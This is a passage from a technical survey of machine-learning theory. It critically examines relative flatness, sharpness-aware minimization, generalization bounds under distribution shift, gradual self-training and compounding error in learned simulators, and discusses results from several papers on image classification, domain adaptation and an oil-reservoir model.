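The same identity applies to the last layer, which multiplies a feature vector φ(x) by a matrix of class weights w. Replacing φ(x) by (I + A)φ(x) is equivalent to replacing w by w + wA, so the matching weight change grows with w itself. A measure of how the loss responds to changes in the features should therefore multiply the curvature by the squared size of the weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, introduced such a measure, relative flatness. A common simplified version is

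κ = ‖w‖² · (total curvature of the loss in w).

A low κ means a flat model. If we multiply w by 10 and divide the features by 10, the predictions stay the same. ‖w‖² grows 100-fold and the curvature shrinks 100-fold, so κ doesn't change, though S_r does. For ordinary least squares, the curvature doesn't depend on w, so penalizing κ amounts to ridge regression, which penalizes ‖w‖².

Petzka and colleagues explain generalization by how well the training sample represents the domain and how robust the loss is to changes in the features. According to *FAM* (2023), which uses relative flatness as a training penalty, relative flatness at a local minimum describes this robustness exactly if labels don't change under small changes in the features. That condition excludes concept shift.

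### A bound for shifted domains that contains sharpness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, use relative flatness to bound the error on a new domain. They divide the space of input–label pairs into K cells, chosen so that the loss differs by at most ε between a training example and any other point in its cell. Let n be the number of samples from each domain, M the largest possible loss, and d the sum, over all cells, of the difference between the two samples' shares in that cell. With probability at least 1 − δ,

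E_ν(θ) ≤ (training loss on μ) + M · d + 2ε + 3M √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n ).

If the shift only moves points within their cells, d = 0. A move across a cell border counts in full, however short it is. The bound therefore behaves roughly like a Wasserstein bound for shifts smaller than a cell, and like total variation for larger ones.

The number of cells, K, is a serious constraint. The last term is below M only if n is more than about 12.5K, or over a dozen examples per cell on average. Splitting the range of each of MNIST's 784 pixels into a dark half and a light half would give 2^784 cells. A partition that follows clusters in the data could use far fewer, but wider cells make ε larger.

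Sharpness enters through ε. Zou and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units whose input weights are random and stay fixed, so that training changes only the output weights. The theorem assumes that the curvature of the loss in the input changes by at most c per unit of distance within a cell, and that the training example with the highest loss in each cell lies within a distance s of the cell's lowest-loss point. Apart from a correction of order (input dimension)/m,

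ε ≤ (s²/2) · (n′κ + (4/3) · c · s),

where κ is the relative flatness on the training set and n′ is a whole number no larger than n. The proof idea is a Taylor expansion around the lowest-loss point, where the slope is zero. The loss at a distance s is then higher by about s²/2 times the curvature in the input, and for this network the curvature in the output weights limits the curvature in the input. The factor n′ relates the example with the greatest input curvature to the rest of the sample.

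As stated, the theorem seems to have a gap, because s is defined only from training examples and a new input elsewhere in the cell can have a higher loss than any of them. If the only training example in a cell is at the lowest-loss point, s can be as small as we like and the bound on ε shrinks towards 0, even though the loss may vary across the cell. Defining s as the distance from the lowest-loss point to the farthest point of the cell closes the gap.

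The guarantee also holds only with some probability over the random weights. For inputs of length √d, where d is now the input dimension, the stated formula gives a probability of about 0.20 when d = 784. The probability approaches 1 only for much longer inputs.

### Flat and confidently wrong

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, study small input changes designed to cause errors. They derive a formula for κ under cross-entropy. For one example with predicted class probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on,

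κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · (sum over classes of p_j(1 − p_j)).

The formula doesn't contain the true label, so a model that is 99% sure of the wrong class is as flat at that example as one that is 99% sure of the right class. In a two-class model, the logit is the score for the true class minus the score for the other, and it changes sign when an input crosses the decision boundary.

| Logit | Probability of the true class | Loss | Size of slope | Curvature |
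|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

If we extrapolate from the slope and curvature at a logit of 5, we expect the loss to rise by about 0.4 when the logit falls to −5, but it rises by 5.0. Walter and colleagues find the same pattern in trained image classifiers, where adversarial changes often carry an image into a large, flat region of confident wrong answers that they call the "Uncanny Valley". They conclude that flatness implies robustness only near the points where it is measured.

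Even the local guarantee needs a correction. Walter and colleagues bound the rise in loss by a term with κ and a smaller cubic term. They leave out the slope because the model is at a minimum, but Opazo objects that only the *average* loss has zero slope there. In the three-example case above, moving one input with label 1 from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, over 210 times the 0.000011 allowed by the published expression.

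Opazo's repaired bound keeps the slope. Let ‖g‖ be the slope of an example's loss in its features, and let D be the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. If the features move by a distance t, the loss rises by at most

t‖g‖ + (D²/8) t².

In the three-example case this gives 0.00232, almost exactly the true rise. Averaging it over a coupling that keeps labels gives a bound on the error difference over features, of the same form as the bound with G and β for smooth losses. One term is the slope in the features and the other depends only on the class weights, so neither is a sharpness.

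Opazo tested both expressions on five CIFAR-10 image classifiers, using 2,048 test images and moving each image's features in the direction that raised its loss fastest. For moves of a thousandth of the feature vector's length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case, and the median slope term was 10.6 times as large as the curvature term. The repaired bound always held, but its median was 1.04 times the actual rise for moves of a hundred-thousandth of the feature vector's length and 38 times for moves of a hundredth.

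Another flaw of the simplified κ is that it can change when the predictions don't. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all of an input's scores equally, so every prediction stays the same. But in the three-example case, changing the two class weights from 0 and 0.693 to 10 and 10.693 makes κ about 450 times larger. The full version of relative flatness doesn't change, and subtracting the average class weight before computing κ also fixes the problem.

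### Does SAM help on shifted data?

The theory covers small shifts at best, but SAM could still help with larger ones. Schapiro and Zhao trained models on one domain and tested them on another without adaptation. Rotated MNIST turns every digit by 60 degrees. Cover Type has 54 features for predicting the type of forest at a location, and its source and target domains are at different distances from water. Portraits contains photographs from American high schools between 1905 and 2013, and the task is to classify gender across the decades. Schapiro and Zhao compared Adam, a common training algorithm, with the original SAM and seven variants, all eight with Adam as the base optimizer. The table gives target-domain accuracy in percent, with the average in the last column.

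| Method | Difference from SAM | Rotated MNIST | Color Shifted MNIST | Cover Type | Portraits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No perturbation | 25.3 | 85.0 | 69.8 | 86.4 | 66.6 |
| SAM | – | 26.1 | 93.9 | 72.3 | 87.8 | 70.0 |
| ASAM | Larger perturbations for larger weights | 26.1 | 93.7 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 69.9 |
| FisherSAM | Scales perturbations by an estimate of curvature | 27.2 | 96.5 | 73.1 | 88.7 | 71.4 |
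| K-SAM | Uses only the examples with the highest loss | 26.0 | 95.4 | 70.1 | 87.7 | 69.8 |
| LookSAM | Recomputes the perturbation every few steps | 25.8 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 88.1 | 70.8 |
| FriendlySAM | Removes the gradient shared by all batches | 26.8 | 95.6 | 73.6 | 90.8 | 71.7 |
| ESAM | Perturbs random weights, uses the most affected examples | 25.8 | 95.7 | 72.4 | 88.3 | 70.5 |
| NoSAM | Perturbs only normalization layers | 24.8 | 95.3 | 72.5 | 87.7 | 70.1 |

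Schapiro and Zhao report average accuracy gains over Adam of 4.76% for SAM and 8.01% for the best variant on each dataset. Each gain is relative to Adam's accuracy, and in percentage points the averages are 3.4 and 5.4. Color Shifted MNIST accounts for about two thirds of SAM's gain, and without it SAM's average falls to 1.6 points.

Color Shifted MNIST is also the dataset whose shift is closest to making the same change to the first layer's weights for every image. Rotation is also nearly the same linear map for every image, but a much larger one, because it moves most of the ink to other pixels. On the rotated digits, SAM gained 0.8 points, and every method got about three quarters of the digits wrong. This difference is consistent with the mechanism, but two datasets are weak evidence for it.

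The comparison also favoured SAM. Adam ran at a learning rate of 0.001 and SAM's base optimizer at 0.01, and the table has no run of Adam at 0.01. A higher learning rate can by itself steer training towards flatter minima, as the stability argument shows for plain gradient descent. Schapiro and Zhao also report the best accuracy over all the settings they tried. They tried five radii for SAM and twenty combinations for FisherSAM, but list only one setting for Adam.

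Choosing the best of several settings inflates the reported accuracy even when the settings are equally good. The accuracies are averages over three runs, and the published spreads are often between 1 and 2 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each average has a standard deviation of about 0.9. The best of five equally good, independent settings would then look about 1.0 point better than it is, and the best of twenty about 1.6 points better. SAM's gains on Rotated MNIST and Portraits were 0.8 and 1.3 points. Its 8.9-point gain on Color Shifted MNIST is too large to explain this way, but the learning rate could account for some of it.

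### Do sharper models do worse?

Another approach is to train many models, measure the sharpness of each, and check whether flatter ones do better. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found that flatter image classifiers tended to withstand adversarial changes better. But *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that, in several cases, sharper fine-tuned models had lower error on shifted data. Walter and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as evidence that sharpness often reflects training settings more than the quality of the model.

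Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR and TinyImageNet. They compared plain training against weight decay (a penalty on large weights), data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and SAM. For CIFAR-10 alone, they plotted 240 trained models for each of two architectures. They measured sharpness in three ways, including relative flatness.

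Models trained with these techniques were often sharper than plain ones, yet they generalized better and were more robust to perturbed images. Among the plain models, flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test performance, but this relation disappeared among models trained with augmentation and SAM. Mason-Williams and colleagues liken the pattern to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined.

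Walter and colleagues' formula may explain part of this. Augmentation and weight decay tend to make a model less certain about its training examples, and κ falls as certainty rises. If the weights and features are equally large, a two-class model that assigns its answers 95% probability has a κ nearly 50 times that of one that assigns 99.9%. A model trained without augmentation or weight decay that has memorized its training set with near-total certainty will therefore look very flat.

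One of the three measures also has a weakness as a test of SAM. It averages the change in loss at 100 points whose distance from the model is 1/200 of SAM's radius. SAM lowers the worst loss at the full radius, and it could do that without affecting this measure.

The most detailed evidence on shifted inputs comes from Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. They trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, weight decay and other settings. They computed 40 measures for each model from the original training data, then tested the models on test images with corruptions, such as noise, and on sequences of gradually perturbed images.

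The main score, Ψ, compares models that differ in one training setting. It is the share of model pairs that a measure ranks in the same order as the outcome, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order, averaged over settings. A score of 0 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The table gives Ψ for five measures and three outcomes: the accuracy lost between the training and corrupted images, between the training and perturbed images, and between the clean test and corrupted images.

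| Measure | Training to corrupted | Training to perturbed | Clean test to corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, as in SAM | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Sharpness scaled by distance from the starting weights | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Largest curvature | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Slope of the loss in the input | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The first two outcomes include the ordinary gap between training and test accuracy, which exists without any shift. The last column is closest to what an error-difference bound limits, since it compares one model on two domains. In that column, sharpness ranks about 55% of pairs correctly, assuming no ties. The slope of the loss with respect to the input, which is the measure closest to the Lipschitz constant in the Wasserstein bound, scores highest of all 40 measures but still ranks only about 58% of pairs correctly.

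The average combines opposite trends. When models differed in weight decay, sharper ones lost more accuracy from clean to corrupted images, with a score of 0.25. When they differed in learning rate, the score was −0.08, so sharper models lost slightly less. The results also depended on the architecture. For the accuracy lost from training to corrupted images, the average score of the sharpness measures was 0.03 for the simplest network, 0.10 for a residual network and 0.17 for the third type.

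Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to choose one model from each of 26 sets. They scored each choice from 0 for the model with the smallest gap between training and shifted accuracy to 1 for the one with the largest. The scores were 0.144 for sharpness, 0.135 for the input slope, 0.178 for accuracy on held-out clean images and 0.394 for random choice. The intervals around the first three overlap, so sharpness may be no better than clean held-out accuracy for choosing a model. A small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy on the shifted images, because a model that does badly everywhere can also have a small gap. Nakai and colleagues limit their conclusions to convolutional networks and these artificial shifts.

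### Do SAM's gains come from flatness?

SAM could improve accuracy without flatness being the cause. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) describes cases in two-layer ReLU networks where some of the flattest models generalize badly, yet training that minimizes sharpness still finds ones that generalize well. In those cases, generalization must depend on the path of training as well as the flatness of the final model. Schapiro and Zhao cite this work when they note that their theory doesn't explain their own results.

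NoSAM's results add to the doubt. The method perturbs only the normalization layers, which hold a small fraction of the weights, so it does not directly penalize sharpness in the rest. Yet it averaged 70.1% in Schapiro and Zhao's tests, against 70.0% for SAM. Mason-Williams and colleagues' results for regularized models also add to the doubt, because SAM's benefits there often came with higher measured sharpness.

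Flatness could still contribute. SAM might lower per-example sharpness, and with it the slope of the loss in the input, even as measures based on the average loss or on confidence rise. Schapiro and Zhao also cite work that explains SAM's robustness to wrong training labels by an implicit limit on the model's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which its outputs change. To separate these explanations, one could train Adam and SAM at the same learning rate, record each model's sharpness and input slope, and check which of these two measures accounts for the difference in accuracy on the shifted data. Schapiro and Zhao's results tables list only accuracies.

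## What happens when a large shift is split into many small ones?

Large shifts often build up gradually. For example, the clothes and hairstyles in school portraits change slowly over a century. Suppose a chain of domains μ_0, μ_1, …, μ_T leads from a labelled source μ_0 to a target μ_T, and let E_t be the error on μ_t. Let Δ be the average Wasserstein distance between neighbouring domains, so that TΔ is the length of the path.

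Intermediate domains help only if the predictor changes along the way. For a fixed predictor, applying the single-step lemma to each step and adding the results bounds the total change in error by L√(R² + 1) · TΔ. By the triangle inequality, TΔ is at least W_p(μ_0, μ_T), so this bound is never tighter than the one from applying the lemma once, to μ_0 and μ_T. In the toy example, ten steps of 0.1 give the same bound as one step of 1, and a path with a detour gives a worse one.

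### Gradual self-training

Usually only the source has labels. Kumar, Ma and Liang proposed a method for this case, gradual self-training, which repeats two steps for each new domain:

1. The current model θ_{t−1} predicts a label for each of n unlabelled inputs from μ_t. These predictions are called pseudo-labels.
2. Training fits a new model θ_t to the pseudo-labels as if they were true.

An earlier two-step example shows why splitting a large shift can work. Two shifts move the second coordinate of the positive points from 1 to 1/3 and then to −1/3, and the negative points mirror them. A fixed classifier that relies on this coordinate ends up wrong on every point. Self-training directly on the final domain doesn't help, because all the pseudo-labels are wrong and the new model learns them.

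After the first shift, however, the old classifier is still right everywhere, so all the pseudo-labels are correct. A new linear classifier with weight norm at most 1 that fits them with zero ramp loss has to rely mostly on the first coordinate. Every such classifier gives all points a margin of at least 0.6 after the second shift. The path length is 4/3 with or without the intermediate stop, but the stop reduces the final error from 1 to 0.

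### A bound that multiplies

Kumar, Ma and Liang bound the ramp loss after one round of self-training. Let d be the longest distance any point has to move within its class, and assume Rd is below 1. Let α be the lowest ramp loss that any model in the model class can reach on the new domain. The argument is short when data is unlimited.

1. The old model is wrong on a share q of the new domain, and q ≤ (old ramp loss)/(1 − Rd), as shown earlier for a fixed predictor.
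2. The ramp loss lies between 0 and 1, so replacing true labels by pseudo-labels changes any model's average loss by at most q. The best model therefore has a loss of at most α + q on the pseudo-labels, and so does the new model, which minimizes that loss.
3. Going back to the true labels costs at most another q.

This gives

new ramp loss ≤ (2/(1 − Rd)) · (old ramp loss) + α,

plus a term of order 1/√n for a finite sample. The factor is at least 2 however small the step is, because the proof counts the wrong pseudo-labels twice. Over T steps the factors multiply, so the bound grows exponentially. With Rd = 0.1 and a source loss of 0.01, ten steps give a bound of about 29 for a loss that can't exceed 1.

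But if the source loss is 0 and each domain allows a perfect fit (α = 0), the bound stays at 0 whatever the factor. This happens in the two-step example, where the factor is 6 at each step.

### A bound that adds

Wang and colleagues replace the multiplication by an addition. Their main theorem is

E_T(θ_T) ≤ E_0(θ_0) + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)),

where O hides constants and Õ also hides logarithms. It covers any Lipschitz loss, while the earlier result covers only the ramp loss. The core of the proof is a bound for one round of self-training:

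1. With high probability, the new model's error on μ_t is at most its average loss on the n sampled inputs with their true labels, plus a term of order 1/√n.
2. On those inputs, the new model's predictions equal the old model's, so the old model has the same average loss.
3. That average is at most the old model's error on μ_t, plus another term of order 1/√n.
4. By the single-step lemma, the old model's error on μ_t is at most its error on μ_{t−1} plus L√(R² + 1) · W_p(μ_{t−1}, μ_t).

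Step 2 assumes that the new model reproduces its pseudo-labels exactly. This is guaranteed if the pseudo-labels are the old model's raw scores and the loss is zero only when prediction and label agree, because the old model then fits perfectly and every best fit must match it on the sample. But this means that self-training leaves the predictions on that sample unchanged, and the algorithm could just as validly keep θ_0 throughout.

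In practice, people often round the scores to definite labels first, and the gain in the two-step example depends on this. Rounding breaks the equality in step 2. If the new model fits the rounded labels with zero ramp loss, the average ramp loss does not rise, because the loss falls to 0 on correctly labelled points and was already at its maximum of 1 on wrongly labelled ones. The average cross-entropy can rise. Suppose the logit for the true label is 1 on 90% of the points and −1 on the rest, which gives an average loss of 0.41. If refitting pushes these logits to 5 and −5, no predicted label changes, but the average loss rises to 0.51.

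The additive bound also can't show that self-training is worth doing. Without self-training, the source model's error on the target is at most E_0(θ_0) + L√(R² + 1) · W_p(μ_0, μ_T). The theorem's bound is larger, because it has the same source error and constant, a path that is at least as long, and further positive terms. In the two-step example it exceeds 1.8, so it is vacuous, although gradual self-training makes no errors there. The theorem limits the damage that self-training can do if the predictions are reproduced, but the benefit must come from something the proof leaves out.

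### Is there a best number of steps?

Chaining the four steps gives E_0(θ_0) + O(TΔ + T/√n), which grows with T. Wang and colleagues consider this at odds with experiments in which a moderately large T worked best. To get a term that falls with T, they treat all nT inputs as one sequence and apply a theorem by Kuznetsov and Mohri on learning from drifting data. The theorem bounds the final model's error on the last domain by its average error over all the domains, plus a measure of how far the domains have drifted, plus terms of order 1/√(nT).

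The average includes E_T(θ_T), the quantity the theorem is supposed to bound. The proof already bounds it with the chain of single rounds, so the additional terms, including the only one that falls with T, make the final bound larger.

Taken at face value, the three terms do have a minimum. Holding Δ fixed, Wang and colleagues minimize TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT) and get

T = (1/(2(1 + Δ√n)))^(2/3).

The value of T that minimizes the bound is never more than 0.63, and for n = 2,000 and Δ = 0.1 it is about 0.2. A path has at least one step, so this formula alone never gives a reason to add an intermediate domain. The "optimal" T is therefore taken to be the larger of this value and W_p(μ_0, μ_T)/Δ, the fewest steps of size Δ that cover the distance. Whenever Δ is at most the distance, the second value is larger, so the "optimal" T is just the distance divided by a step size chosen beforehand. If the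 step size can also be chosen, a single direct step minimizes the bound.

Including the hidden logarithms could change this. For a three-layer network, they make the last term √((ln nT)^7/(nT)). With n = 2,000, a fixed path length and all other constants set to 1, the best T rises to about 130, but the bound at that T is about 16.

The multiplicative argument better explains why several steps can work better than one. Suppose each new model fits its rounded pseudo-labels with zero ramp loss. Its loss on the true labels is then exactly q, so the wrong labels enter the proof only once and the factor per step falls to 1/(1 − Rd). Neither paper states this version, but it follows from the steps above. The table splits a total move with R · (distance) = 4/3 into T equal steps and shows how much the source loss can grow in total.

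| Steps T | Wrong labels counted twice | Wrong labels counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 2 | 36 | 9 |
| 5 | 151 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 4.2 million | 4.0 |

In the last column, more steps help, and the factor approaches e^(4/3) ≈ 3.8. With finite samples, each round also adds an error that later rounds multiply, which limits the benefit of more steps. If each round adds exactly 1/√n and the source loss is 0.01, the best number of steps T is 2 for n = 2,000 and 5 for n = 1,000,000. The best T is therefore above 1 and grows with the amount of data, but the perfect-fit condition is demanding because a domain with points close to the old decision boundary can't meet it.

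Wang and colleagues ran gradual self-training on Rotated MNIST, Color Shifted MNIST, Cover Type and Portraits, with three sample sizes for each dataset, and averaged each result over 20 runs. The target error first fell and then rose as T increased, which supports the existence of a best T but not their formula for it.

Labels for the intermediate domains would avoid wrong pseudo-labels. In *Algorithms and Theory for Supervised Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) bound the final error in this setting by the target error of the model that does best on average over all the domains, plus 3TLΔ and several terms that fall as T grows. For losses up to 1 and 95% confidence, one of those terms drops below 1 only with at least 15 domains. They conclude that a longer history isn't always better. Older domains supply more examples, but from distributions farther from the target,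 so a much shorter history looks best when n is large. Apart from sampling terms, training only on the last labelled domain comes within 2LΔ of the lowest possible target error, as shown earlier for robust and ordinary training.

### Sharpness at every step

Schapiro and Zhao extend the additive bound to gradual self-training with SAM. Their Theorem 2 replaces TΔ by

T · (Δ + average weight shift + average sharpness),

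where the weight shift is the distance between the parameters of successive models. It also multiplies the PAC-Bayes sampling term by T. That term was already about 55 in the earlier example with a million parameters and 2,000 samples, so ten steps make it about 550.

When we split a fixed path into more steps, Δ shrinks and TΔ stays the same. A model's sharpness at a fixed radius r need not shrink with the steps, and if it stays the same, its total grows in proportion to T. A sharpness of 0.0125, the value from the earlier example with curvature 10, adds 0.125 over ten steps and 0.625 over fifty.

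Like the single-step lemma, the theorem doesn't need this term, and the intermediate domains don't tighten its bound. The earlier two-term bound holds for any two models and any two domains, so we can apply it once, from θ_0 on μ_0 to θ_T on μ_T. The distance between θ_0 and θ_T is at most the sum of the weight shifts, and the distance between μ_0 and μ_T is at most TΔ, so this single application gives a smaller bound than the chain.

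In the experiments, the intermediate domains affected target accuracy far more than SAM did. The table shows target accuracy in percent for gradual self-training with both optimizers and, from the earlier comparison, for Adam without adaptation.

| Dataset | T | Adam, no adaptation | Adam, gradual | SAM, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 50 | 25.3 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| Color Shifted MNIST | 10 | 85.0 | 96.7 | 97.2 |
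| Cover Type | 25 | 69.8 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| Portraits | 10 | 86.4 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Average | | 66.6 | 89.5 | 90.2 |

SAM's average gain over Adam was 0.7 points, down from 3.4 without adaptation. (The 0.82% that Schapiro and Zhao report is relative to Adam's accuracy.) On every dataset except Cover Type, the gain was smaller than the spread of Adam's results (1.2 to 1.9 points). FriendlySAM, the best variant, gained 1.1 points on average. Some of the variants that need less computation did much worse than Adam on Rotated MNIST, where K-SAM lost 8.7 points and LookSAM lost 4.3.

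### Which path?

If the error grows with the path length TΔ, the intermediate domains should lie on the shortest path between source and target, the Wasserstein geodesic. Along this path, every point moves in a straight line to its partner under the optimal coupling, and all points arrive at the same time. He et al. prove that TΔ equals W_p(μ_0, μ_T) when the domains lie in order along a geodesic, and is larger otherwise.

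This advice is problematic for images. Suppose a picture has a single bright pixel that moves ten places to the right. If it moves one place at a time, each step switches one pixel off and another on, so each step has length √2 and this natural path has length 14.1. The direct distance is only 1.4, because a single ten-place move also changes just two pixels. On the geodesic, the pixel fades out in its old position while another fades in ten places away. Similarly, the halfway point of the geodesic between a digit and its rotated copy is an image of both overlaid, whereas a half-rotated digit still looks like a digit.

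Self-training can also fail to track the labels along the shortest path between two domains. Suppose one class is at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and the shift rotates both by 180 degrees, so that they swap places. With six rotations of 30 degrees, gradual self-training with a linear classifier gets every label right, and the path length is 3.1. The direct distance between the two domains is 2. One shortest path moves the classes straight through each other, and halfway along it both are at (0, 0), where no classifier can separate them. Another leaves the inputs in place and gradually changes their labels, which self-training can't detect.

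He and colleagues avoid both problems by assumption. They work with a network's features instead of pixels, and assume that the distribution of labels given the features is the same in every domain. Their algorithm, GOAT, generates the missing intermediate domains:

1. Solve a linear program for the cheapest coupling between the features of two neighbouring samples.
2. For each matched pair, place points at equal intervals on the line between them, weighted by the mass that the coupling assigns to the pair.
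3. Run gradual self-training through the given and generated domains.

They also say that under this assumption the distance between joint distributions reduces to the distance between feature distributions. That isn't true in general. In an earlier example, two domains shared a labelling rule and their inputs were 0.008 apart, but the joint distance was at least 0.8. The geodesic between feature distributions is therefore not always the one the error bound refers to.

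Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the linear program with a learned flow. Their method, FlowGDA, trains a network to predict the direction and speed at which a feature vector should move to get from one domain to the next. The training target is the difference between two paired feature vectors, so the method needs no critic like the one Shen and colleagues used for alignment. A second network moves the labelled source features to the current domain, where the original source classifier must still assign them their true labels. Every step therefore uses real labels instead of a chain of pseudo-labels.

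| Method | Rotated MNIST | Color Shifted MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best direct alignment | 51.6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | not reported |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8 | 74.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 |
| GOAT | 86.4 | 91.8 | 83.6 | 69.9 |
| FlowGDA | 97.0 | 99.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |

The table shows the target accuracies that Huang and colleagues list. The ranking depends heavily on the setup. In tests by Schapiro and Zhao, plain gradual self-training reaches 93.8%, 96.7% and 93.3% on the first three datasets, up to 23 points higher than in this table, and on Portraits it beats FlowGDA's result here. Removing the requirement that source features keep their labels lowered FlowGDA's accuracy by 2.3 points on average, more than removing any other component.

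The theorem that Huang and colleagues offer as an explanation applies to a fixed classifier. It adds up the W_1 distances between the feature distributions of neighbouring domains, plus λ, the error of the best shared predictor. By the triangle inequality, the summed distances are at least as large as the direct distance between the first and last domains, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an advantage from splitting the shift into smaller steps.

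One experiment tested the choice of path by rotating digits from 0 to 60 degrees with a single intermediate domain, whose angle varied. Accuracy was highest and most stable when that angle was near 30 degrees, and worst with no intermediate domain. The additive bound is the same for every stop on a shortest path, so it can't explain why the middle worked best. The multiplicative bound can, because for a given total distance, the product of its two factors 1/(1 − Rd) is smallest when the steps are equal.

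### Forgetting earlier domains

A model that has adapted to the target may do badly on the source. The additive proof of Wang and colleagues needs a bound on this, because it averages the final model's error over all the domains. It goes along the path and back again:

1. Self-training leads to E_T(θ_T) ≤ E_0(θ_0) + O(TΔ + T/√n).
2. The single-step lemma, applied to the final model, gives E_0(θ_T) ≤ E_T(θ_T) + L√(R² + 1) · W_p(μ_0, μ_T).

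The source error therefore rises by at most about twice what the bound allows for the target, under the same assumption about pseudo-labels as before.

Some forgetting is unavoidable. Every model in the class has errors on the two domains that add up to at least λ, so E_0(θ_T) ≥ λ − E_T(θ_T). In the rotating-classes example, the source and the target have the same inputs with opposite labels, so a classifier that is right on the target must be wrong on the whole source. If a single model can do well on both domains, forgetting comes from the training method, and a better method can reduce it.

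Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Green Wireless Communications with Neuromorphic Continual Learning*, measured forgetting in a network that recognizes hand gestures from signals sent over a radio channel. They trained it in eight environments in turn, each with a weaker signal than the last. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy in the earlier environments dropped sharply. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, slowed the loss, but accuracy in the first environment still fell by about 10% by the end. The accumulated penalties also made it harder for the network to learn, so its performance in the later environments suffered.

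The paper's own method switches parts of the network on or off according to the Wasserstein distance between channel distributions, so that similar environments share more of the network. Combined with a penalty on weight changes, it largely prevented forgetting and averaged 78% accuracy over the eight environments. The method needs to know the current environment, which it identifies from known test signals. A model couldn't identify its environment this way if its inputs looked the same in two environments.

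### Models fed their own outputs

A model's errors return as labels in self-training, and as inputs in a simulator that predicts one time step after another. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (Etienam, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that replaces a slow simulation of an oil field. The network predicts the pressure and the amounts of oil, water and gas in 113,344 cells over 30 steps, using each prediction as the input for the next.

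Let e be the largest error the network makes in one step from a correct state, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of its output with respect to the input state. The true system and the network start from the same state.

1. After some step, let the two states be a distance a apart.
2. In the next step, the network turns this distance into at most L · a.
3. It also adds its own new error of at most e, so the new distance is at most L · a + e.

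After t steps, the distance is at most

e · (L^t − 1)/(L − 1),

or t · e if L = 1. Running both from the same random starting state also gives a coupling of the true and predicted states, so W_2 between their distributions has the same bound. With e = 0.003 and t = 30, the bound is as follows.

| L | Bound after 30 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 1.15 | 1.30 |

When L is below 1, the bound never exceeds e/(1 − L), however long the simulation runs, and when L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. The two theorems on self-training have the same structure. Kumar, Ma and Liang's bound multiplies the old error by at least 2 at each step, and Wang and colleagues' bound multiplies it by 1.

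Etienam and colleagues state that when the network's Lipschitz constant L is above 1, the gap between the loss in training, where each input is a true state, and the loss in use, where inputs are the network's own predictions, grows exponentially. Their proof shows only that an upper bound on the gap grows exponentially. Suppose the true system halves a number x at each step, and the network computes 0.5x + 0.003 for x between −1 and 1 but has a slope of 1.15 outside that range. Its Lipschitz constant is 1.15, yet starting from 0, its predictions stay within 0.006 of the true values because they never leave the range from −1 to 1.

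Their measurements do fit the idea that some quantities are unstable. When they trained a network only on true states, its predictions of gas content explained 38% of the variation by the end of the 3,298 days, against 96% for oil. Gas moves through rock in sharp fronts, where small errors can grow. A network trained on its own predictions, with a penalty for violating the equations of fluid flow, kept the figure for gas above 90% throughout. Because both the training inputs and the penalty changed, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

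They also write that the bound accurately predicted the collapse of the gas predictions at around day 1,250, using L ≈ 1.15 and e ≈ 0.003. If the time steps are equal, day 1,250 is step 11, where the bound is about 0.07. An upper bound can show that an error this large is possible by then, but it can't predict that the error will occur.

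## Can the bound be computed from data, and is the number informative?

To compute the error-difference bound L_x · W_1(μ, ν), we need the largest slope of the trained model's loss, L_x, and the distance between the domains, W_1(μ, ν), which we have to estimate from samples. The bound is informative only if it is smaller than the largest value the loss can take.

### The distance between two samples

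In practice we have only samples μ_n and ν_n, of n points each, from the domains μ and ν. A linear program computes W_1(μ_n, ν_n) exactly. By the triangle inequality, this differs from W_1(μ, ν) by at most W_1(μ, μ_n) + W_1(ν, ν_n), the distances between each domain and its own sample. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) bounds the sampling error in W_p for every p and every dimension d. On a line, the error in W_1 shrinks as 1/√n. In three or more dimensions it generally shrinks as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data, or about 1,000 times as much in ten dimensions.

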